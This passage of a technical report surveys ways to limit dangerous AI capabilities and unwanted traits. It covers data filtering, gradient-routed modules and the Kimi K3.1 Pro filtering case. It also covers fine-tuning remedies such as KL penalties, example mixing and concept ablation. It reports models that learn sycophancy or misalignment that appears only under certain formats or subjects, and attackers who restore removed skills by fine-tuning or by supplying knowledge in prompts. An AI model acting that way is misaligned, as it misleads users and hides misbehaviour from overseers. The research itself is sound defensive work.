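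Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, which the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure. They fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered twin, and compared filtering with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

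Loss also overstates how well the method works, because the method stops the model from training on exactly those tokens. The results on complete questions are therefore more convincing. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model on science and other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the answer from the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

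Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in their own filtered models. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned this, so its further progress depends more on facts about the subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at much larger scales if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

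Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control, since a model has to recognise a subject to refuse to discuss it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

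They think the result was good because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The drawback is that small models with token filtering were much worse than the twin at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give them different rules for different parts of the removed subject.

### Labelling errors and late filtering

Even the best classifier's labels differed from the autoencoder's on 11% of tokens, and the autoencoder's labels also contained mistakes. To measure the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases had a smaller effect.

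A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the unwanted text, along with much harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the subjects the developer wants it to learn from what remains, but it will perform somewhat worse on everything for a given amount of computation.

The labels don't have to be very detailed. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels also outperformed that classifier, while document classifiers did not. This matters for exploits because a company can probably collect documents about them much more easily than it can label every line.

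Still, the labels in these experiments came from models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training. A company building a frontier model cannot get labels from a model far more capable than its own. Its classifier may also miss text that builds a skill without mentioning the subject. Exploit development depends on debugging and on knowing how programs use memory, and a classifier that looks for text about exploits would leave most text on those topics in the training data.

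Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. A company therefore can't rely on filtering only the last and most carefully chosen part of its data.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on a larger model and a more dangerous subject in *Deep ignorance* (2025). They used a blocklist of suspicious terms to help remove documents about biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. Rathi and Radford report that this filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

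The protection was much weaker when someone supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt, for instance by letting the model search for documents. The filter had removed facts about a subject, but the model could still read a technical text and reason about it. Safeguards added after pretraining held up better against this attack, so O'Brien and colleagues' two results support combining them with filtering.

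The coding company's customers will want an assistant that can read documentation on the web, where people also publish detailed accounts of old exploits. An assistant trained on filtered data could read one of these accounts and perhaps adapt the exploit to another program. Filtering probably offers more protection when the necessary knowledge won't fit in a prompt, or when nobody has written it down clearly.

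### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, provided a commercial example in October 2026 when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the filtered model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

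Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. Filtering reduced that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth, to 48.

The size of that fraction depends on the scale. Near the top of a test, a few points can represent a large difference in ability, and filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. On the log-odds scale, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to predict benchmark scores, filtering removed about 27% of the gain, so most of it still remained.

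The evidence doesn't show that the remaining 48 points came from general coding skill, mainly because Moonshot filtered so late. If they did, filtering could never achieve much against exploits. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* places the removed material in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage of further training on selected text after the main pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, so whatever that base had already learned about security was still there.

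The base model had evidently learned a good deal about security. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro then received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. This may have taught it to better use the security knowledge it already had, rather than to derive exploits from ordinary programming.

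Reinforcement learning could also have improved planning, tool use and persistence, which aren't coding skills but help in a long attack. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. A gain of about five points in coding is some reason to look for other causes of a 48-point gain in hacking, although scores on different tests aren't directly comparable and a small general improvement can cause a big jump on a task with many steps. Some cyber material may also have escaped the filter.

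To separate these explanations, Moonshot would need a third model, pretrained without the security material and then given the same reinforcement learning. If that model also scored around 80%, general skills would be the likely cause. If it scored far lower, the likely cause would be security knowledge the base model had kept from pretraining.

For now, the case shows that late filtering can weaken a capability in a very large model and still leave that capability much stronger than in the previous version. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot trained it. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on the missing material, and the 9.5-point gap doesn't indicate how long it would take to close.

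### Gradient routing

Filtering gives a developer one model without the capability. A developer who also wants a version that has it, such as the coding company with its vetted security team, must pay for more training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues instead proposed using the label on each piece of training data to determine which weights learn from it.

After each batch, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each weight. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a switch. In simplified form,

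$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,r_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where $\theta_j$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. The switch $r_j$ is 1 if that weight may learn from the current batch and 0 if it may not. If only a few chosen weights learn from texts about exploits, the developer can delete those weights afterwards and should lose little else.

The modules that Roland and colleagues propose use this idea. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In each layer of an ordinary language model, a large block processes the information for each token. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a much smaller module beside it for each restricted subject. If $E_1$ is the core, $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the added modules and $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the block, then the output is

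$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

The core is always on, so $m_1=1$. Each of the other $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the data determines which of these modules are on during training, and the developer decides after training.

| Training batch | Parts that are on | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything that is on |
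| Text on a restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core and other shared weights only sometimes |
| Text without a label | The core and all modules | Everything |

In the experiment on dual-use subjects, the researchers let the shared weights learn from half of the batches on restricted subjects. If the weights learned from none of these batches, the separation would be cleaner, but the general model would lose useful knowledge and the modules would have less to build on. The researchers also switched on a random module in a fifth of the batches of general text, so that the shared weights would work well with or without one.

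Both settings need care. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues let the shared weights learn from every restricted batch, and a little fine-tuning brought the removed topics back almost completely. When they switched on a module in every general batch, the core came to depend on a module being present and performed noticeably worse without one.

A developer can serve the model without a capability by setting that module's $m_i$ to 0, or publish it without the capability by deleting the module's weights from the file. The module can also run at partial strength. In these experiments, raising $m_i$ from 0 to 1 gradually restored the model's ability in the subject, while performance on general text stayed the same.

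### How closely the modules match filtering

Roland and colleagues measure success with the compute ratio, where 0.7 means that a model predicts a subject as well as the baseline, trained on all the data, did after 70% of its training. They describe the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps by a curve of the form

$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

with constants $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ fitted separately for each subject. Because the loss falls so slowly, small differences in loss become large differences in computation. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and $s_0$ negligible, a loss 5% above the baseline's would give a ratio of $1.05^{-10}$, or about 0.61.

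The smallest experiment used a model with 26 million weights and about 2 million children's stories, sorted by topic. Four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and each of the others with only one. They also tried an unlearning method and a method that trains a model without the four topics and then adds an adapter for each. The table gives average compute ratios. For its last column, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

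| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost exactly matched filtering with a single training run. The adapters seem to remove topics best, but the underlying model was also worse at general stories because part of its training budget went to the adapters. Unlearning failed the fine-tuning test because the removed topics returned almost to the baseline. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules to 20, the kept and removed topics stayed clearly separated, although removal became slightly less effective.

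The next experiment used real dual-use subjects and a model with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The scientific papers in the general data had the same format, so that a model could not do well on virology just by learning what papers look like.

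GRAM again came close to filtering in what it kept and what it removed, and this time the adapters did about as well. But the adapters did worse when several were on at once, because they interfered with one another. GRAM's modules worked together even though the researchers had never trained them all together on labelled data. A hospital that needed both virology and the private code could use both modules without losing much of either. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why GRAM has this advantage.

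They then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology as the only subject kept. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects, and a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less of their ability in those subjects.

Part of that growing resistance comes from the design of the test. The fine-tuning sample was always about half a million tokens, but the training data grew with the model. The sample therefore equalled roughly a fifth of the training text on a given subject for the smallest model, but only about a five-hundredth for the largest. An attacker who collected more material for a larger model would do better than these results suggest.

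The largest model also did unexpectedly well on virology when that module was on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined batches at that size, and expect the correct score to be close to that of filtering. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, so the results at those sizes are less certain.

### Why the two measures differ so much

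A compute ratio of 0.77 is a slowdown of only about 1.3 times, which seems tiny beside the 7,000 times in Rathi and Radford. GRAM's average ratio on the subjects removed in the dual-use experiment was not much lower, at about 0.7 in a version with 200 million weights.

Ordinary document filtering gives similar ratios in the same experiments, so the gap doesn't mean that GRAM is thousands of times less effective. Much of the gap probably comes from the test text. Rathi and Radford stripped non-medical tokens from their medical test set, while Roland and colleagues measured the loss over whole documents, in which most words are ordinary. When Roland and colleagues examined single sentences, removing a module raised the loss mainly on a few specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics. Averaging over all the words dilutes this effect.

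The amount of data also differed. Each restricted subject made up only 0.25% of the tokens in the dual-use experiment, so even the baseline had limited opportunity to learn it. Rathi and Radford got their highest figure by removing single tokens, which Roland and colleagues did not try.

The evidence for GRAM has an important gap. Roland and colleagues relied on loss, which doesn't show how much a model with a ratio of 0.7 on cybersecurity papers could help with a real attack. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, confirmed their result with exam questions and free answers.

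### Missing labels

With perfect labels, filtering is the standard that GRAM is meant to match. But when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in tests on models with 400 million weights, GRAM did better than filtering at keeping out the restricted subjects. Filtering kept all unlabelled text as general, so the model learned the restricted subjects from the text whose labels were hidden, and its compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85. The adapter method had the same problem and the same ratio. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, with only a small loss on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99).

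GRAM lets every part of the network learn from unlabelled text. The researchers think most of the restricted knowledge in this text still collects in the modules instead of spreading through the core, a process that earlier work on gradient routing calls absorption. Once labelled examples have made a module specialise in virology, that module also responds most strongly to unlabelled virology papers, so most of the new learning about virology collects there. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly, and they had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good results.

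Missing labels are also easier to deal with than wrong ones. GRAM could treat unlabelled batches differently because they were identifiable during training. If a classifier confidently marks a text about exploits as general, the core will learn from it and nothing will send that knowledge to a module. Rathi and Radford found that wrong labels made filtering much less effective, but nobody has run the same test on GRAM. A sensible precaution would be to treat any text classified with low confidence as unlabelled.

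### Choosing between filtering and modules

| | Data filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost of five capability profiles | Five full runs | One full run |
| Compute ratio on restricted subjects with half the labels missing | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| How the developer restores a capability | More training on the missing data | Switching on a module |
| Largest model in a controlled comparison | 6.9 billion weights | 5 billion weights |

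The fivefold saving only matters to a developer who wants several profiles. For a single restricted model, filtering costs no more than GRAM and is simpler, because it doesn't change the network or the training code. The classifier adds only a small fraction to the cost of pretraining. To cover every combination of four restricted subjects, a developer would need 16 training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. However, GRAM makes the model somewhat larger, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want the added complexity in a production system.

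Being able to restore a capability easily is convenient for the developer but a risk if someone steals the weights. A thief who copies a complete GRAM model can switch on every module, while one who copies a filtered model has to find the missing data and train on it. This difference disappears for an open-weight release if the developer deletes the modules first.

Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, Rathi and Radford also expect that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing subject afterwards at a reasonable cost, but that this would still be expensive for an attacker. The coding company needs only one additional capability, so it could filter exploits out of pretraining and then train an adapter on them for the vetted team. In the dual-use experiment, adapters on a filtered model did about as well as GRAM when only one was on. The company would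 have to watch the model with the adapter for the broad changes in behaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. GRAM becomes more attractive if the company expects to add more restricted subjects or can't label its data well.

Neither method can separate skills that depend on the same knowledge, such as repairing and exploiting a software flaw. A bug report often describes the flaw, shows an attack and gives the fix. Token filtering could remove the attack and keep the rest, but a model that has learned from thousands of flaws and their fixes may still work out much of what was removed.

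It is still uncertain whether these results hold for larger models and after later training. The largest models in these controlled comparisons are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer filtered only the later stages of training. Roland and colleagues also stopped after pretraining, so they don't know whether the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained network into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

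## Limiting what fine-tuning can change

A company that has controlled what its model learns in pretraining still has to fine-tune it, and even narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Suppose the coding company fine-tunes its assistant on conversations in which engineers help users find bugs, and the engineers always agree with the user's diagnosis because it happens to be right. The assistant may get better at debugging, but it may also learn to agree with users who are wrong. The company wants the assistant to apply the debugging skill to new programs without carrying over the habit of agreeing. Training that achieves this is called selective generalisation.

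### The problem stated formally

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of doing this with only a few examples of good behaviour. Let $T$ be the task data, $G$ the range of situations outside the task, and $A$ the small set of good examples. The developer trains on $T$ and $A$ and wants a model $f_\theta$ that scores well on three measures at once:

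$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[s_{\text{task}}(f_\theta)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{G}[s_{\text{capability}}(f_\theta)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{G}[s_{\text{alignment}}(f_\theta)].$$

Three scores measure performance on held-out task examples, how far the wanted skill carries over to other situations, and how well the model behaves in those situations (the alignment score). A developer could keep the alignment score high by not training the model, so a remedy only counts as a success if the other two scores also hold up.

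If $A$ covered every situation in $G$, the company could simply train on it, but nobody knows in advance where the bad behaviour will appear. To imitate this, Azarbal and colleagues kept $A$ below a quarter of the size of the task data and chose examples that left many of the affected situations uncovered.

### Mixing good examples into the data

The simplest remedy is to add the good examples to the training data and fine-tune as usual. If they have too little effect, the developer can give them more weight:

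$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(T)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(A),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the good examples.

The danger is that the model learns only the good examples. Azarbal and colleagues showed this with a small model that had learned to colour points by a rule that depended on an accompanying word. They retrained it to swap the colours when the word was about a positive emotion. Its accuracy for every other category of word, such as foods and animals, fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category corrected the answers for that word, but usually for little else. With five words from a category, accuracy also began to recover in categories they hadn't added. It recovered most slowly for words about negative emotions, probably because they are close in meaning to the positive ones.

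Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, choose the good examples more carefully. They deliberately make several models misaligned, then calculate how badly these models and an aligned model predict each candidate answer. If $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models and $L_{\text{al}}$ that of the aligned one, the score of a candidate is

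$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon},$$

with a small constant $\varepsilon$ for stability. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one does not. Many of the top candidates were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed those.

### Adding a KL penalty

A developer can also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

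$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to store passwords unencrypted. The original model answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time. After some fine-tuning, the split is 60% to 40%. The divergence of the new model from the original is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx -0.24+0.55=0.31.$$

If the original model had output "yes" only 1% of the time, the same change would give a divergence of about 1.18. So the penalty is largest when the new model often produces answers that the original almost never produced.

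The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses a set of anchor prompts, on which the model should go on behaving as before. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on a batch of task data.
2. Run the current model and the frozen copy on a batch of anchor examples, and average the divergence between their predictions for each token.
3. Multiply this average by a constant $\beta$, add it to the task loss and update the weights.

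In symbols,

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(T)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x)\big)\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. If the developer trains an adapter, switching it off gives the original model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

The KL penalty is closely related to mixing. If the good answers in the mix come from the original model, their expected loss is $-\sum_y p_0(y)\ln p_\theta(y)$, which equals $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\|p_\theta)$ plus a constant. Mixing then amounts to a KL penalty with the two models swapped. A reader asked Azarbal and colleagues why the two methods had nonetheless performed so differently, and they replied that their good answers had not come from the original model. Mixing taught the model the patterns of that dataset, whereas the penalty used the same data to keep the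 model's behaviour close to what it had been.

### Results on bad medical advice

Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. The harmful advice stands in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. They used about 300 helpful and harmless answers as examples of good behaviour.

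Plain mixing made the model's answers to general questions slightly worse. Giving the good examples more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave the two best trade-offs. Another team independently found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data.

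Kaczér and colleagues got much better results by mixing good examples into the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers (insecure code, and legal, medical and security advice) and added 5% of good examples. The figures below are averages over the four datasets. The model was meant to learn to give bad answers on the training subject, so a high figure in the last column means that it learned the task.

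| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Each underlying figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The KL penalty nearly halved what the model learned of the task, while mixing did not reduce it. But Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training data itself, where it directly opposes learning the task, whereas Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate prompts.

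Differences in the quality and variety of the good data are the more likely reasons why mixing worked in one experiment and failed in the other. The amount doesn't explain it, since 5% of this training set is about 270 examples. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that some of their good answers were good only compared with a worse alternative, and a more varied safety dataset worked better for them. They also counted any answer scoring below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cut-off of 30, so milder lapses counted against mixing only in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment.

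The type of example also matters. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that make a model misaligned by teaching it unpopular tastes in art. Mixing in examples of the model describing itself worked better than mixing in ordinary harmless conversations. When such examples made up a third of the data, the training set was 50% larger.

A low misalignment rate after mixing can also be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answers as a Python string, as in the coding data, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still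 22.3%.

The trigger can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe and without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also tried to repair the insecure-code model by training it on 10,000 examples of good conversation, but it still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the coding data. As with the old and modern bird names, the model apparently learns when to misbehave from the contrast between good and bad examples.

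### Arithmetic data that taught a model to agree

The other experiment by Azarbal and colleagues is closer to the coding company's problem. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In the data, some users asked for the answer, while others proposed one and asked the assistant to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed.

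The intended skill spread to a related task. The model also got better at finding remainders, which is needed to find a common divisor but does not appear in the fine-tuning data. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, spread too. The model more often confirmed false claims about arithmetic, capital cities and medicine, even when it answered a direct question correctly. The increase was largest for mathematics.

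The good examples were corrections of users who had named the wrong capital city. With these, a KL penalty gave a promising trade-off between mathematics and honesty. So did penalising changes in the model's internal activations on the same examples. Gradient projection did best. If $g_T$ is the gradient from the task data and $g_A$ the gradient from the good examples, this method replaces $g_T$ with

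$$g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A.$$

A small step along what remains improves the task without changing the loss on the good examples.

Results varied a lot across the six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. Corrections about capital cities did not stop the model from confirming wrong common divisors; only good examples about common divisors did. The coding company should therefore include conversations in which an engineer politely rejects a wrong diagnosis, rather than rely on corrections about geography.

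### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no good examples. It prevents the model from using an unwanted concept while it learns the task. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way. Run the copy and the original on the same text, and record how their internal activations differ.
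2. Find the main directions of this difference, either with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or another model read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, removing those directions from the activations at chosen layers throughout training.
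5. Stop removing them once training is over, and use the model normally.

If $h$ is the vector of activations at a layer and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions, the fourth step replaces $h$ with

$$h-QQ^{\top}h.$$

For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1,0)$, removing that direction leaves $(0,4)$. The removal also applies during gradient computation, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening that direction at that layer.

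*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT's results on insecure code with those of its own method, GRASP. The comparison uses a coding model with 32 billion weights, which wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on held-out tasks |
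|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with principal components removed seven eighths of the misalignment and kept 83% of what the model had learned about the task. The autoencoder version kept slightly more of the task but removed only 40% of the misalignment. These rates exclude incoherent answers. When those answers are included, the rate for ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%, so the results depend heavily on how researchers treat incoherence.

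CAFT only works if someone recognises the unwanted concept, which is difficult when the side effect is a surprise, as emergent misalignment was. Removing a direction can also take away something the task needs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP to avoid both problems. It fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest single direction of change in each part of the adapter, and then starts again while blocking change in those directions. This leaves the original model's use of those directions intact. The method assumes that the unwanted trait dominates the change in the weights, and the researchers chose datasets for which that was plausible.

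### Misleading cues and directions that are hard to remove

An unwanted trait can also be a misleading cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. On political questions unrelated to finance, the probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473. GRASP reduced this to 0.397, while a version of CAFT that found its directions automatically reduced it only to 0.459. CAFT might do better if a person carefully selected the directions.

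Part of the difficulty may be that networks store a concept in several places. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tested classifiers that had learned misleading cues in images. Removing one direction from the image model scored 22.6 on a test of recognising blond hair, while training the classifier on altered images, which taught it to ignore the cue, scored 70.6. The researchers attribute the gap to redundant copies of the concept in other directions.

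Choosing the right concept to remove matters as much as removing it fully. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking concepts that reflected data artefacts improved a medical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse.

Longer training can also undo the protection. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) picked 20 internal features that could both cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They added a penalty for fine-tuning that pushed these features beyond their original levels in the harmful direction, rather than removing the features. Averaged over six subjects, this cut misalignment by 93% and task performance by about 4%, a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave. But misalignment gradually returned with longer training. Their tests suggest that it came back through other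 directions in the same layer or in earlier layers, because misalignment stayed lower when they also blocked newly found features.

A similar penalty can reduce subliminal learning of a teacher's traits. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured a student's movement towards a malicious trait and penalised it only when it went outside a small permitted range. Malicious answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the task. As with CAFT, the developer has to know which trait to measure.

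### Why success on emergent misalignment can mislead

Riché and colleagues object that a method can do very well on the usual tests of these remedies by blocking all generalisation. In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the wanted behaviour is narrow, such as bad medical advice, and the unwanted behaviour is its spread to other subjects. But a developer normally wants a new skill to spread, and a method that also prevents this, as early stopping does, would be of little use.

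The KL penalty sometimes blocks learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0–1% to 30–38%, depending on the version. With the KL penalty, accuracy did not rise. Mixing in good examples did not impair learning.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) describes a fixed KL penalty as a permanent compromise between the task and the original model. If the penalty applies to the training prompts and the two goals have equal weight, the best compromise averages the log-odds of the original model and the task data. For example, if the original model gives the newly correct answer 0.1% of the time and the task data give it 99% of the time, the compromise gives it only about 24% of the time, however long training lasts. The paper proposes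 penalising divergence from the model's own recent state instead. This removes the conflict, but the model can then drift in small steps until it fully matches the task data, including any unwanted traits in the data.

The penalty did no such damage on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers appear in the text accompanying the questions, so the original model may already have given them some probability, whereas it would be confidently wrong about swapped symbols. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also found that staying close to the original model limits learning on ordinary tasks. Training on more varied prompts combined with worked reasoning helped models generalise to new instructions and harder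 problems, which the penalty did not achieve.

The experiment on common divisors partly answers the objection, because the mathematical skill was meant to spread and a KL penalty still looked promising. However, better arithmetic doesn't require different answers about capital cities, so the penalty hardly conflicted with the skill. A skill that should show in every answer, such as stating how confident the model is, would conflict with the penalty on almost any anchor prompt. Riché and colleagues compared methods over nine set-ups where both traits could spread, and the KL penalty did worst of the established methods, while CAFT also fell behind the leaders. Emergent misalignment is also an unreliable measure, since Rao and colleagues found that both its appearance and its repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

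### Choosing a remedy

Mixing is the best starting point when fine-tuning has to teach something quite new, such as a customer's private programming language, because it doesn't hold the model to its old answers. Adding 5% more data also raises the cost of training by only about 5%. The good examples need to be varied and close to the situations where the model might misbehave. Mixing can leave misalignment hidden, so it is especially important to test the model in the format of the training data.

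A KL penalty suits smaller adjustments to a model that already behaves well. It can get more out of a few mediocre examples because it uses the original model's behaviour on those prompts as well as the written answers. The company should choose anchor prompts whose answers the new skill shouldn't change, and try several values of $\beta$. It should also keep the penalty on during any later fine-tuning, since Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training without it lets misalignment spread again.

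CAFT makes sense when the company lacks good examples but can inspect the network and recognise the unwanted concept. It requires an additional fine-tuning run, and someone has to interpret the directions. Customers who fine-tune the assistant through the company's servers can't use CAFT themselves, because they have no access to the assistant's activations.

Whichever method the company uses, its test should include a skill that is meant to generalise beyond the training data. For the debugging data, the test should check whether the assistant finds bugs in unfamiliar programs as well as whether it rejects a wrong diagnosis. An assistant that passes only the second check may have learned very little.

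## Supplying the unwanted trait during training so that it is not learned

A KL penalty or CAFT holds a model back from an unwanted trait, such as the habit of agreeing with users in the coding company's debugging data. Inoculation instead makes the model show the trait throughout training by a means that the developer removes afterwards, such as an instruction to agree with the user. Because the instruction already makes the model agree with the user, training needs to change the weights very little to match the data.

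The gradient shows why. If the model gives the training answer a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$. The network computes $p$ from raw scores for the possible answers, and training pushes up the score $z$ of the answer in the data in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}=1-p.$$

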